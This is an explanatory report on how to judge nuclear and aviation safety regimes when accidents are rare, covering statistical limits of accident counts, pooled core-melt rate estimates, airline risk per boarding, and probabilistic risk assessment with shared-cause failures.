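# Evaluating nuclear and aviation safety regimes with few operators and rare accidents

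## Why rare accidents make safety regimes hard to judge

Governments regulate nuclear power and commercial aviation mainly to prevent disasters that almost never happen, such as a reactor meltdown or the crash of a full airliner. A safety regime is the combination of rules, regulator, inspections, penalties and industry practices that governs one such hazard in one jurisdiction. Legislators, auditors and the public want to know whether these regimes work. Analysts of road safety can start from the number of deaths because traffic kills people every day, but reactors and airliners have too few accidents for that. Rules for frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, may raise the same difficulty, so the methods tried on reactors and airliners may be relevant there too.

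A regulator whose industry has had no disaster may be good, lucky or untested, and the accident record is the same in each case. A good regulator has reduced the risk. A lucky one has left the risk high, but no accident has happened yet. An untested one relies on defences that would fail under some strain no plant has yet experienced, perhaps an extreme flood or an unusual combination of faults.

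The US National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's account of how a dangerous system can run for years without an accident. In his account, small failures occur all the time in complex technologies, but safety devices and skilled staff absorb them. Occasionally two or more failures combine in a way nobody foresaw and defeat the safety devices, a danger that the accident record does not show beforehand.

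Before April 2010, many observers presumed that US offshore drilling rules were working well, and President Obama said in a speech that technology had made drilling significantly safer. Weeks later, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing millions of barrels of oil. Most of the rules were narrow, each aimed at one source of risk, while the industry's risks increasingly came from interactions between equipment and people. The National Academies judged that this weakness was apparent in principle before the disaster but had not yet shown up in incident data.

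A disaster is not conclusive evidence that a safety regime is bad either. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster* presents the argument of regulation scholars Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese that only a ban removes a risk entirely, so a disaster can occur even where regulation functions perfectly. An accident should still lower confidence in a regime, but how far depends on how many accidents a good regime would have had over the same period, which nobody knows.

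### Three regimes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency, oversees commercial reactors, nuclear materials and radioactive waste. It posts at least two inspectors permanently at each power plant and combines their findings with performance data from the companies that run the plants. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, the NRC rated 95 reactors for 2025 and put 90 of them in its highest performance category. The other five had one or two items of low safety significance to resolve. The 95 include Palisades in Michigan, which had regained its operational status but had not restarted. That probably explains why the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear explained* lists 94 operating reactors, at 54 plants, as of March 2026. The baseline inspection programme alone takes thousands of hours per reactor, so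 the NRC has detailed information about its plants, but very little of it concerns actual disasters.

The Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN) regulated nuclear safety in France until the end of 2024. A law of 21 May 2024 merged it with IRSN, an institute for nuclear safety expertise, according to the parliamentary science office OPECST. The combined body, ASNR, began work on 1 January 2025, with 325 inspectors and a budget of €380 million for the year (ASNR, 2025). French rules mainly set safety objectives and leave much of the technical detail open (ASNR, 2026). One operator, EDF, runs every power reactor in the country, including the new reactor at Flamanville and 56 older units (Batinfo, *Report of the Court of Auditors*).

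For 2025, ASNR judged that the quality of operation at EDF's plants had "remained satisfactory". It noted fewer cases of installations running outside their planned limits, but renewed shortcomings in how staff controlled the configuration of plant systems. Four fires outside the nuclear zones triggered on-site emergency plans but did not affect safety. ASNR compared EDF with its own earlier years because France has no other operator of power reactors.

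The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees aircraft, airlines, airports and air traffic. It must approve an aircraft's design before the aircraft can carry passengers, a step called type certification, and it lets manufacturers' employees do part of the work. Boeing and Airbus make most large airliners, and the FAA and its European counterpart each certify both companies' aircraft. Airlines are far more numerous, and they fly the same few models. An evaluator therefore has plenty of data on how airlines operate but much less on how well the FAA approves designs. New models of large airliner are rare, and a design flaw can be present in every aircraft of that model.

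France has few nuclear operators, and aviation has few manufacturers. The United States has several nuclear operators and dozens of plants, which an analyst can compare. That comparison shows which plants run better under the NRC, but it can't isolate the NRC's effect because the NRC regulates them all. Every country has few regulators, usually one for each hazard.

### What an evaluation can measure

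The OECD has proposed evaluating regulatory policy by looking in turn at inputs, processes, outputs and outcomes. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) explains that evaluation starts with inputs because a policy can be adopted with hardly any money or staff to carry it out. Metzenbaum (2015), writing about environmental enforcement, separates intermediate objectives, such as firms' understanding of the rules and their motivation to comply, from ultimate ones, which include making harm less frequent and less severe. Metzenbaum counts compliance as both kinds of objective because a society also values lawfulness for itself.

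For reactors and airliners the possible measures fall roughly into four levels.

Activity means what the regulator does, such as completing inspections, spending hours on them and issuing penalties. The figures are plentiful and exact, but they can hide large differences in quality. A count of inspections would, for example, give equal weight to two very different kinds of pipeline inspection in the US. The US pipeline regulator gives state inspectors an 11-page form for local gas networks, with about 50 mostly yes-or-no questions. Its own auditors of long-distance gas pipelines work from a 132-page manual and must judge the quality of an operator's risk analysis.

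Compliance is a closer measure of safety because it concerns what operators do, but it is useful only as far as the rules capture the danger. The National Academies cite research on hazardous chemicals which found that some smaller firms moved stocks off-site to get under the threshold for regulation. The firms complied on paper, but some of the chemicals were then kept in unsafe conditions. Offshore workers use the term "pencil-whipping" for safety paperwork that bears little relation to practice.

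Proxy measures count more frequent events, such as scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns) and near misses between aircraft, in place of rare accidents. The evaluator has to assume that the proxy and the accident share causes, and that a fall in one signals a fall in the other. That assumption may be wrong, and being easy to count is a poor reason to choose a proxy. The National Academies committee warned of the "streetlight effect", named after the drunk who looks for his keys under the lamppost because the light is there.

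Accidents are clearly relevant to judging a safety regime, since the regime exists to prevent them, but they also provide the least data. The American reactor fleet adds fewer than a hundred reactor-years of experience each year, far too few to show whether the rate of a very rare event has changed. Measures further removed from accidents provide more observations, but each step away requires another assumption about how those observations relate to accident risk.

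### The missing counterfactual

More data alone would not show whether a safety regime works, because that depends on whether more accidents, or worse ones, would have happened without it. Evaluators call what would have happened without the regime the counterfactual. The National Academies' *Decision Making for the Environment* (2005) defines a programme's causal effect as the change in outcomes that would not have occurred without it. Without a given rule, outcomes might have stayed the same, got worse, or improved anyway because technology improved. *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation* describes a credible counterfactual as the most demanding part of judging a rule after the fact.

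Some US states required factories to draw up plans for preventing pollution, and others did not. The economist Lori Bennear compared toxic emissions at more than 30,000 facilities across the two groups. After controlling for other differences, she estimated that the planning rules had cut emissions by about 30 percent. Six years on, the facilities under those rules no longer showed a statistically significant improvement. Her method needed thousands of facilities, a group outside the rule, and an outcome that every facility could report every year.

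Evaluators studying disasters have no unregulated group for comparison, because the NRC regulates every American power reactor and every large jet that carries airline passengers has been certified by some authority. Comparing countries is also difficult because companies may already follow similar rules elsewhere, a problem the National Academies describe for offshore drilling. A multinational company based in Britain, where regulators had long required a safety management system, may have changed little when the United States introduced a similar requirement. The American rule would then appear to have little effect on that company, even if such rules matter a great deal. The same problem arises with aircraft manufacturers, who must satisfy American and European authorities with the same product.

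Analysts can try to estimate the effect of a rule in advance, and the US Department of Transportation has a settled way of doing so for cars. Aiken and Brumbaugh, in *Assessing Risk, Effectiveness, and Benefits in Transportation Regulation* (2023), set out the general form:

benefits = target population × effectiveness × willingness to pay

The target population is the number of people whom the relevant kind of crash has killed or injured. Effectiveness is the share of those deaths and injuries that the required technology would have prevented, and willingness to pay gives their prevention a monetary value. Analysts can estimate effectiveness from crash tests, simulations, or comparisons of vehicles with and without the device. The estimated benefit depends on a historical count of victims, so it is zero if the count is zero, however large the danger. Aiken and Brumbaugh note that relying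 on this count is a limitation for risks that have yet to appear in the record.

### The National Academies study of 2018

The fullest general treatment of the problem is a National Academies study requested by the US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration. After a series of major pipeline failures in the 1990s, the agency began requiring operators to set up their own programmes for finding and controlling risks, in addition to meeting its detailed technical requirements. Nearly 20 years later, it still had to defend that choice to Congress, courts and accident investigators, and it could not tell from trends in incident reports whether the rules were suited to preventing rare catastrophes. It asked the National Academies to compare "prescriptive" with "performance-based" regulation. A committee of 14 studied pipelines in the United States and Canada and offshore oil in the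 United States, Britain and Norway. The committee addressed its advice to regulators of all high-hazard industries, but it did not study reactors or airliners in the same depth.

The committee found the two labels too confusing to use, because people applied "performance-based" to rules that demanded no particular performance. Instead, it sorted rules by whether they address one contributor to an accident (micro) or the overall risk (macro), and by whether they prescribe an action (means) or a result (ends).

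| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Install a particular type of valve | Show that a building's occupants can get out within a set time |
| **Macro** | Establish and carry out a safety management programme | Avoid a transportation accident, or face liability |

The classification matters for evaluation because the four types of rule produce different evidence. An inspector can check compliance with a micro-means rule, such as whether a valve is in place, but the valve is only remotely connected to the disaster. A micro-ends rule yields a measurable result, provided the regulator has picked one that matters. Liability for accidents works partly by making firms careful beforehand, which an outsider can hardly observe. Macro-means rules, the type that prompted the study, are especially hard to evaluate because most firms already had some management system before the rule took effect,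 so its benefit is only the improvement it added. The NRC relies extensively on both micro-means and macro-means rules.

The National Academies concluded that incident data seldom reveal changes in the risk of rare catastrophes. The committee found only a few estimates of what management rules had achieved. An index that Norway's offshore regulator built from its safety data suggested that the likelihood of a major accident had fallen by about half in a decade. Major accidents were too rare to check that figure, and even if it was right, nobody could say how much of the fall the rules had caused. Insurance data showed that damage claims fell 40 percent over roughly ten years after American chemical plants came under a similar rule, but that drop could not be firmly linked to the rule either. Bennear's pollution study was the only one the committee knew of that could support a causal claim,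 and it concerned routine emissions.

The committee advised regulators to reason about which type of regulation fits the circumstances. Specific rules make sense if the sources of risk are well understood and common to most firms. If the sources differ from site to site and arise from interactions, the regulator should consider requiring management systems as well, if it has the staff to audit them and the firms have the skill to run them. The National Academies' closing chapter, *Summary Assessment*, adds that regulators may work with industry to track near misses and other precursors, which are events that could have led to an accident but did not. These data may be too weakly correlated with major accidents to serve as a legal standard, but they may help a regulator monitor the effects of its actions.

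This is sensible advice for choosing a rule, but it can't be used to check afterwards whether the choice was right, since a well-matched rule can still fail in practice. The committee did not assess whether the American or the North Sea approach had made drilling safer. That was outside its remit, and it said catastrophes were too rare for such an assessment to be practical. It also found a lack of systematic empirical research on how well different types of rule work.

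For nuclear power and aviation, researchers, auditors and investigators have looked for evidence in:

- counts of past accidents
- accident probabilities calculated from models and tests
- near misses and precursors
- before-and-after studies, and natural experiments in which a change reached some plants or firms and not others for reasons unrelated to their safety
- inspection findings and operators' own reports
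- case studies that compare national regimes
- reviews by foreign regulators, industry peers and insurers
- inquiries after accidents

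## Counting past accidents

The most direct way to judge a safety regime is to divide the number of accidents under it by its operating experience. For reactors, analysts measure that experience in reactor-years, each equal to one reactor operating for one year.

### How much experience a count needs

Suppose a country has had no accidents in n reactor-years. Its true accident rate, λ per reactor-year, may still be above zero. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of having none in n reactor-years is e^(−λn). The 95 percent upper limit on λ is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

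e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if no accidents occur in n reactor-years, the accident rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that a regime's rate is below 1 in 10,000 reactor-years therefore requires 3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. The 95 American reactors would take about 315 years to accumulate that many. A single accident in that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 reactor-years. Designs, staff and rules would also change many times over three centuries, so the result would not describe any one regime.

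Comparing two regimes takes much more. Suppose regimes A and B have the same number of reactor-years, and B has twice A's accident rate. The evaluator looks at how a total of N accidents divides between them. If the regimes were equally safe, each accident would have a 1/2 chance of happening in B, but with the doubled rate the chance is 2/3. A conventional test accepts a 5 percent risk of finding a difference where there is none (two-sided, with a critical value of 1.96) and asks for an 80 percent chance of finding the doubling if it is real (a value of 0.84). The standard formula then gives:

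N = [(1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3)) ÷ (2/3 − 1/2)]²

N = [(0.980 + 0.396) ÷ 0.167]² ≈ 68 accidents

At rates of 1 and 2 in 10,000, the two regimes together have three accidents for every 10,000 reactor-years that each of them operates. Sixty-eight accidents would therefore take roughly 227,000 reactor-years in each regime, or about 2,400 years with a fleet the size of the American one. The whole world had accumulated a little more than 19,000 reactor-years by the end of 2021, according to Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*

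Bigger differences take less data to detect. If B's accident rate were ten times A's, nine accidents in total would be enough. At rates of 1 and 10 per 10,000 reactor-years, that would take about 8,200 reactor-years in each regime. Counting accidents can therefore identify a very bad regime, but only after that regime has had about eight of them.

### Estimates of the nuclear accident rate

Because no single country has enough experience, most researchers pool data from all the world's reactors. In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt, an accident in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts, in every 3,704 reactor-years. That is well above the rates engineers had calculated from models. They counted four core melts in power reactors up to the end of 2011: Chapelcross in Scotland (1967), Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979),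 Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011). They divided that count by 14,766 reactor-years. They treated the melting of three reactors at Fukushima as one accident because the same earthquake and tsunami caused all three.

Chance could easily have produced more or fewer than four core melts. At 95 percent confidence, a count of four is compatible with an expected number from 1.09 to 10.24, or a rate between 1 in 13,548 and 1 in 1,442 reactor-years. For a world with 443 reactors, Rose and Sweeting forecast about three core melts in 25 years, with an interval from 0.8 to 7.7.

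Their estimate assumes that every reactor has always carried the same risk. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) examined that assumption in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* They fitted four models to a list of ten core melts between 1959 and 2011, and compared each model's estimate for 2010 with its estimate after Fukushima.

| Model | Rate per reactor-year, 2010 | Rate per reactor-year, 2011 | Change |
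|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 | up 8% |
| Constant rate, combined with an earlier engineering estimate | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,300 | up 8% |
| Rate with a steady time trend | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 | 3.3 times |
| Recent years weighted more | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 510 | 44 times |

They prefer the last model, a Poisson exponentially weighted moving average. Each year it multiplies the weight of all earlier accidents by a factor, ω, before adding the new year's data. They estimated ω at 0.81, so an accident ten years ago counts about 13 percent as much as a new one. If ω were 1, every year would count equally and the simpler models would be enough. A statistical test rejected that value, with a p-value below one in a million.

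Escobar Rangel and Lévêque conclude that accidents in different years are not independent. Most reactors running in one year are still running the next, and designs, working practices and regulation change slowly, so a recent accident is better evidence about today's fleet than one from the 1960s. This is plausible, but the weighted model has no separate time trend, so a decades-long decline in risk might give the same test result even if the accidents were independent.

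The abstract describes the rise in next-year risk after Fukushima as tenfold, although the estimates in the paper differ by a factor of 44. By either figure, one accident raised the estimate enormously. The 2010 estimate was low because the list has no core melt between 1989 and Fukushima, and the model had discounted nearly everything earlier. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque defend the jump as realistic. They argue that evidence that large tsunamis could reach the site had been available since the 1980s, that the operator and the regulator ignored it, and that other countries may have plants with similar weaknesses. Their argument is reasonable, but it is based on knowledge of how Japan regulated its reactors, not on the accident count.

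A count of core melts also gives Three Mile Island, which released little radiation, the same weight as Chernobyl. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) instead measures accidents by their cost. It lists 174 events at nuclear facilities since 1946 and adds up property damage, clean-up, evacuation, lost production, fines and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death. Its main analysis covers events that cost at least $20 million. The frequency of these events fell from the 1970s, dropped sharply after Chernobyl, then levelled off at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year, or about one a year worldwide. Their median cost also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards.

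The largest losses did not shrink. For the period after 1980, Wheatley and colleagues fitted a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event costs more than x is

P(cost > x) = (x ÷ $20 million)^(−0.55)

On this curve, events costing ten times as much are only about 3.5 times rarer. With an exponent this small, the curve's average cost is infinite. In practice, the worst accident so far dominates the total. Fukushima, at $166 billion, accounts for nearly 60 percent of the cost of all 174 events. A regime could therefore halve the number of costly events and leave the expected harm almost unchanged if it prevented only moderate ones.

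The heaviness of the tail is estimated from a handful of disasters, so forecasts based on it are very uncertain. The 2015 paper gave a 50 percent chance of another loss on Fukushima's scale within 50 years. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), by the same team, put that period at 60 to 150 years.

### What counts as an accident

Much of the disagreement between these estimates comes from what the researchers chose to count.

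| Events counted | Number | Approximate rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Core melts with a major release of radiation (Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 2 | 1 in 7,400 |
| Core melts in power reactors (Rose and Sweeting) | 4 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Core melts, including early and experimental reactors (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque) | 10 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Events costing at least $20 million (Wheatley and colleagues) | about 100 | 1 in 330 to 1 in 500 |

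The figure in the first row comes from simple division, using Rose and Sweeting's total of reactor-years. The last row gives the recent rate, not the average since the 1950s. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque chose core melts as a compromise between having enough events to analyse and counting only the largest releases of radiation, of which there had been two.

Researchers disagree on which accidents were core melts. The list of ten includes six that are not among Rose and Sweeting's four: three at early American reactors, two at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. Rose and Sweeting deliberately left out experimental reactors, and the two lists they worked from did not record the French and German accidents as core melts. Lévêque's *The risk of a major nuclear accident* (2013) dropped one of the American reactors because it was not connected to the grid.

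The estimated risk can also depend on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. Two months after the disaster, the engineer Bernard Laponche and the economist Benjamin Dessus wrote in a French newspaper that a nuclear accident in Europe within 30 years was a statistical certainty. They divided four destroyed reactors (one at Chernobyl, three at Fukushima) by 14,000 reactor-years, multiplied by Europe's 143 reactors and 30 years, and got more than 100 percent. The result, 1.2, is an expected number of accidents, not a probability. The chance of at least one accident is about 71 percent by their count, and 46 percent if Fukushima counts as one accident.

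The choice of events even affects whether the industry seems to be learning. In Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's time-trend model, the core-melt rate fell by about 11 percent a year. Their list includes three accidents at early American reactors, when the world had few reactors, and these contribute a good deal to the high starting rate. Rose and Sweeting thought four core melts too few to test for learning, so they used two longer lists that included lesser events. One, from the *Guardian*, had 16 relevant events and showed no significant trend. Without the earliest years, which include a 1957 accident, the estimated rate even rose slightly. The other, compiled by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, had nearly 100 events. In that list, the rate fell from 0.010 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, a decline that was statistically significant but modest for an industry whose total experience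 had grown 150-fold.

### One rate for many regulators

The four core melts behind the estimate of 1 in 3,704 happened over 44 years in four countries, under four different regulators and in four types of reactor. The pooled rate averages over these countries and others that had no core melt, so it can't be used to tell whether one regulator is better than another. Rose and Sweeting apply it to the United States and forecast 0.7 core melts there in 25 years. That forecast assumes American reactors are as dangerous as the world average, an assumption that an evaluator of the NRC would want to test.

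A single country's record is more relevant but contains very little information. Excluding experimental and demonstration plants, the United States had one core melt in a commercial power reactor in 3,731 reactor-years up to the end of 2011. The 95 percent interval for its rate runs from about 1 in 147,000 reactor-years to 1 in 670. The regulator could be superb or could be overseeing a core melt about every seven years, and the record would fit either. France had 1,813 reactor-years over the same period. Rose and Sweeting count no core melts there, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 600. Including the two Saint-Laurent accidents gives an interval from 1 in 7,500 to 1 in 250. These records can't show which country had the lower risk, and they cover decades of regulation under rules that have since changed.

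Counts of lesser events are large enough to compare regions, but they depend on how events are found and how their costs are measured. For 1980 to 2014, Wheatley and colleagues recorded 31 costly events in 4,212 reactor-years in North America and 12 in 4,813 in Western Europe. The North American rate was about three times as high, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. But they searched English-language sources, which probably cover American plants better than French or German ones. Their measure of cost also includes fines, legal claims and lost production, so a strict regulator that fines operators and keeps faulty plants shut may push more events over the $20 million threshold and make its own record look worse.

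Rose and Sweeting found the same pattern in Sovacool's list. In most countries the number of events rose in proportion to reactor-years, but the United States had 54 events where the trend in other countries predicted about 15. They could not tell whether American plants had more accidents or whether more of their accidents became public. The second would be a reporting effect, a difference in recorded incidents caused by detection and disclosure rather than safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency could help settle the question, since member states must notify it of events above a certain severity, but it makes each notification public for only 12 months.

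### What airline records can show

Airlines provide much more data. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, estimated in *Moving Up* (2013) that there were roughly 150 million scheduled passenger flights worldwide from 2008 to 2012, or 30 million a year. By the rule of three, one year of that traffic without a fatal accident would put the fatal accident rate below 1 in 10 million flights.

Barnett prefers to measure safety by death risk per boarding, the chance that the holder of a randomly chosen boarding pass dies on the journey. The MIT News article *Study* reports the latest estimates, which Barnett and Jan Reig Torra published in 2024.

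| Period | Passenger death risk per boarding, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk has roughly halved every decade, and the trend is far too large and long to be luck. A single year is much less informative. MIT News gives 12 deaths for 2017 and 473 for 2018. Learmount's *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis* reports that 2025 had slightly fewer fatal accidents than the recent yearly average but 420 deaths, against an average of 276, and that more than half of the 420 died in one Air India crash.

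Risk also differs widely between groups of countries. In *Cross-National Differences in Aviation Safety Records* (2010), Barnett found that the death risk per flight from 2000 to 2007 was about 1 in 14 million in rich countries, 1 in 2 million in newly industrialised ones and 1 in 800,000 in the rest of the developing world. Almost no country had a risk close to the world average of 1 in 3 million. For 2018 to 2022, Barnett and Reig Torra again used three groups. The first consists of the United States, most of Europe, China, Japan and a few others, and the second includes Brazil, India and South Korea. The risk per boarding was about 1 in 80 million in both groups. In the third group, which contains all other countries, it was 36.5 times as high as in the first.

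The results also depend on the measure used. Barnett used to favour death risk per flight, which weights each crash by the share of passengers killed, so a crash with no survivors counts the same whether the aircraft was full or half empty. But this measure also gives small and large aircraft equal weight, and in most of the world the aircraft in fatal accidents were smaller than average. For 2008 to 2012, Barnett found that the middle group's risk was three times that of the richest countries per flight but only 1.1 times per boarding.

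Researchers can use these figures to compare broad groups of countries, to compare decades, and to check whether countries with better scores in international audits have fewer accidents, but not to rank the leading regimes. In *Airline Safety* (2019), Barnett tested whether death risk for 2008 to 2017 varied among the traditional rich countries and found less variation than expected from chance alone. Their regulators may be equally good, or there may have been too few crashes to separate them. From 2018 to 2022 the first two groups had only seven fatal accidents between them. If two regimes with equal traffic shared seven accidents, a conventional test would find a difference only if all seven had happened under the same regime.

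Grouping countries by their results makes the gap between groups look wider than it is, because some of the countries with the best results in any period will have been lucky. Barnett moved China into the safest group because its risk for 2008 to 2017 was 1 in 79.6 million, against 1 in 7.4 million for the rest of its original group. In 2022 a China Eastern Airlines crash killed 123 passengers, the only major accident in the first two groups from 2018 to 2022. The crash shows how much one accident can change a country's figures, though it does not prove that China's earlier record was luck.

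Even a large, real difference in safety between countries may not come from their regulators. For 2000 to 2005, Barnett (2006) put the death risk per jet flight at 1 in 13 million on rich countries' airlines and 1 in 1.5 million on those of developing countries. On routes between rich and developing countries, both groups of airlines had the same risk, 1 in 1.5 million. There were probably few crashes on these routes, so the match may be partly coincidence. Still, it suggests that airports, air traffic control or conditions along the route account for part of the gap, and the authority that licenses an airline controls only some of these.

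Barnett attributes each accident to the airline's home country, which is sensible for judging airlines but not type certification. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one flown by an Indonesian airline in 2018 and the other by an Ethiopian airline in 2019. Both crashes count in the third group of countries, although the FAA in the United States had approved the design.

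## Calculating risk from models and tests

Regulators must decide whether a new reactor or airliner is safe before it has any accident record, so they rely on calculations. For reactors, the usual method is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines the probabilities of equipment failure and human error along each sequence of events that analysts have modelled. Its best-known result is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of core-damaging accidents per reactor-year.

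### Event trees

An event tree starts from an initiating event that disturbs normal operation, and it branches wherever a safety system may work or fail. In an example with invented numbers, a plant loses its outside electricity supply once in 50 years. Diesel generators should then start and keep the core cool, but they fail 1 time in 100. If they fail, a steam-driven pump should take over, and it also fails 1 time in 100.

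| Generators | Steam-driven pump | Frequency per reactor-year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0198 | Core safe |
| Fail | Works | 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.000198 | Core safe |
| Fail | Fails | 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000002 | Core damage |

This sequence would damage the core once in 500,000 reactor-years. A full PRA covers many initiating events, from burst pipes to falling aircraft, and adds up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage. Analysts also include human errors. Lévêque gives the example of an operator with a 1 in 5,000 chance of ignoring a flashing light.

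Some assessments also cover what happens after core damage. ExternE, a European study of energy costs published in 1995, used a core melt frequency of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years and assumed that radiation would escape from the plant in one in five melts. Multiplying the two gives one release in 100,000 reactor-years. The most extensive assessments also estimate deaths and contamination.

### Shared causes of failure

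Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the systems fail independently. Suppose instead that 5 percent of each system's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a mistake by the same maintenance team. The chance that both fail is then the chance of a shared failure plus the chance of two separate ones:

0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.0005 + 0.00009 = 0.00059

Multiplying by 0.02 for the loss of power gives about 1 in 85,000 reactor-years, six times the original estimate. Shared causes also reduce the benefit of more reliable equipment. If each system failed only 1 time in 1,000, the estimate would fall a hundredfold with independent failures but only about twelvefold with shared causes.

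The initiating event may also disable the safety systems. If a flood that cuts the power and disables both systems comes once in 1,000 years, it alone raises the core damage frequency to at least 1 in 1,000 per year. Similarly, at Fukushima, the earthquake knocked out the regional grid and the tsunami flooded the backup diesels. Lévêque cites an estimate, based on old records, that tsunamis of eight metres or more reached the plain behind the plant about once every 1,000 years.

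The sociologist John Downer describes several aviation cases in *When Failure is an Option* (2009). In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, which restarted only after the plane had left the cloud. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. On another airliner, the same maintenance staff worked on all three engines and left the seals out of the oil lines on each. The Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight in 1996 because its guidance computer and the identical backup both shut down when the same number was too large for them to process.

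Engineers try to avoid shared failures by giving backups different designs. Experiments suggest that this helps, but less than it would if the backups failed independently. Engineers cannot easily measure how much dependence remains, because two good systems fail together too rarely to observe in a laboratory.

Backups can add risk if one failure damages other equipment. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine, with engines that each fail on one flight in ten. One in ten of these failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of disaster is then about 2.8 percent per flight with two engines and 3.9 percent with four.

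### Core damage frequency as a target

The MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen led the first large PRA, a study for the US Atomic Energy Commission published in 1975. It estimated that core damage would occur once in 20,000 reactor-years, with an upper bound of about once in 3,300. The commission wanted to reassure the public and circulated a misleading summary that compared the risk of dying in a nuclear accident with that of being hit by a meteorite. The NRC, which had taken over safety regulation, rejected the summary in 1979.

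Rasmussen's method stayed in use longer than his estimates did. His team had found that small leaks in the cooling system could be a frequent cause of accidents, and that operators could stop a sequence of faults or make it worse. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 involved both a leak and operator error, and it renewed interest in PRA. In 1990 the NRC assessed five plants and found an average core damage frequency of about 1 in 11,000, according to Escobar Rangel and Lévêque. By 1997 it had published results for all 108 American plants. EPRI, the industry's research institute, later reported that the fleet average had fallen fivefold since the early 1990s, and by 2008 it estimated the frequency at around 1 in 50,000.

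*A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual international target for core damage frequency at operating reactors as 1 in 10,000 per year. The NRC's safety goals concern the risk to people's health, but it uses core damage frequency as a practical substitute. It also uses core damage frequency to screen new requirements. A proposal that goes beyond "adequate protection" must reduce the calculated risk of core damage by a set amount before NRC staff carry out a full cost-benefit analysis. In Britain, an operator that meets its numerical target must still reduce risk further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

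A low or falling core damage frequency is weaker evidence of a regulator's success than it looks, because the estimate can fall when the analysis changes. ExternE's figure of 1 in 20,000 came from EDF's first studies of its 900-megawatt reactors in the late 1980s. EDF's later, more detailed studies gave an estimate ten times lower. Some of that fall may come from real improvements, but we can't tell how much from the figures alone.

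Japanese utilities report core damage frequencies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, so they would already meet a national target of 1 in 10,000. A target of 1 in a million would be demanding, but Zheng and colleagues fear that utilities would adjust their models, perhaps unconsciously, until they met it. Japan's regulator comments on the utilities' assessments but does not check them rigorously and independently. Zheng and colleagues propose that each utility set a target below its own current estimate, commit to physical improvements to reach it, and recalculate the starting point every ten years. This would encourage improvement, but a utility could still inflate its initial estimate to make the reduction easy.

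### Why the models and the record disagree

*The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) contrasts an accident rate of about 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, based on past accidents, with a rate of about 1 in a million from probabilistic risk assessment. With 400 reactors worldwide, the first rate implies a major accident every 25 years and the second implies one every 2,500 years. But the higher rate applies to accidents that release a lot of radiation, while the lower one applies to core damage of any kind, so the gap would be wider if both rates covered the same kind of accident.

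| Source of estimate | Core damage, per reactor-year | Large release, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Past accidents worldwide | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| ExternE, from early French assessments | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Areva's design target for the EPR | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |

Areva developed the EPR, the design of the new reactor at Flamanville. Part of the thousandfold gap comes from comparing this new design with every power reactor ever built. Lévêque compares the record with assessments of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 and finds a tenfold to hundredfold gap.

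Bad luck could explain the worldwide record if the true rate was 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, but not if it was 1 in 100,000. At the higher rate, the chance of four or more core melts in the 14,766 reactor-years that Rose and Sweeting counted would have been about 6 percent. At the lower rate, it would have been about 1 in 57,000. The American record of one core melt in 3,731 reactor-years is much less surprising, because the NRC's 1990 average of 1 in 11,000 implies a 28 percent chance of at least one. The gap between the worldwide record and the estimates is therefore little evidence that the NRC's own estimates are wrong.

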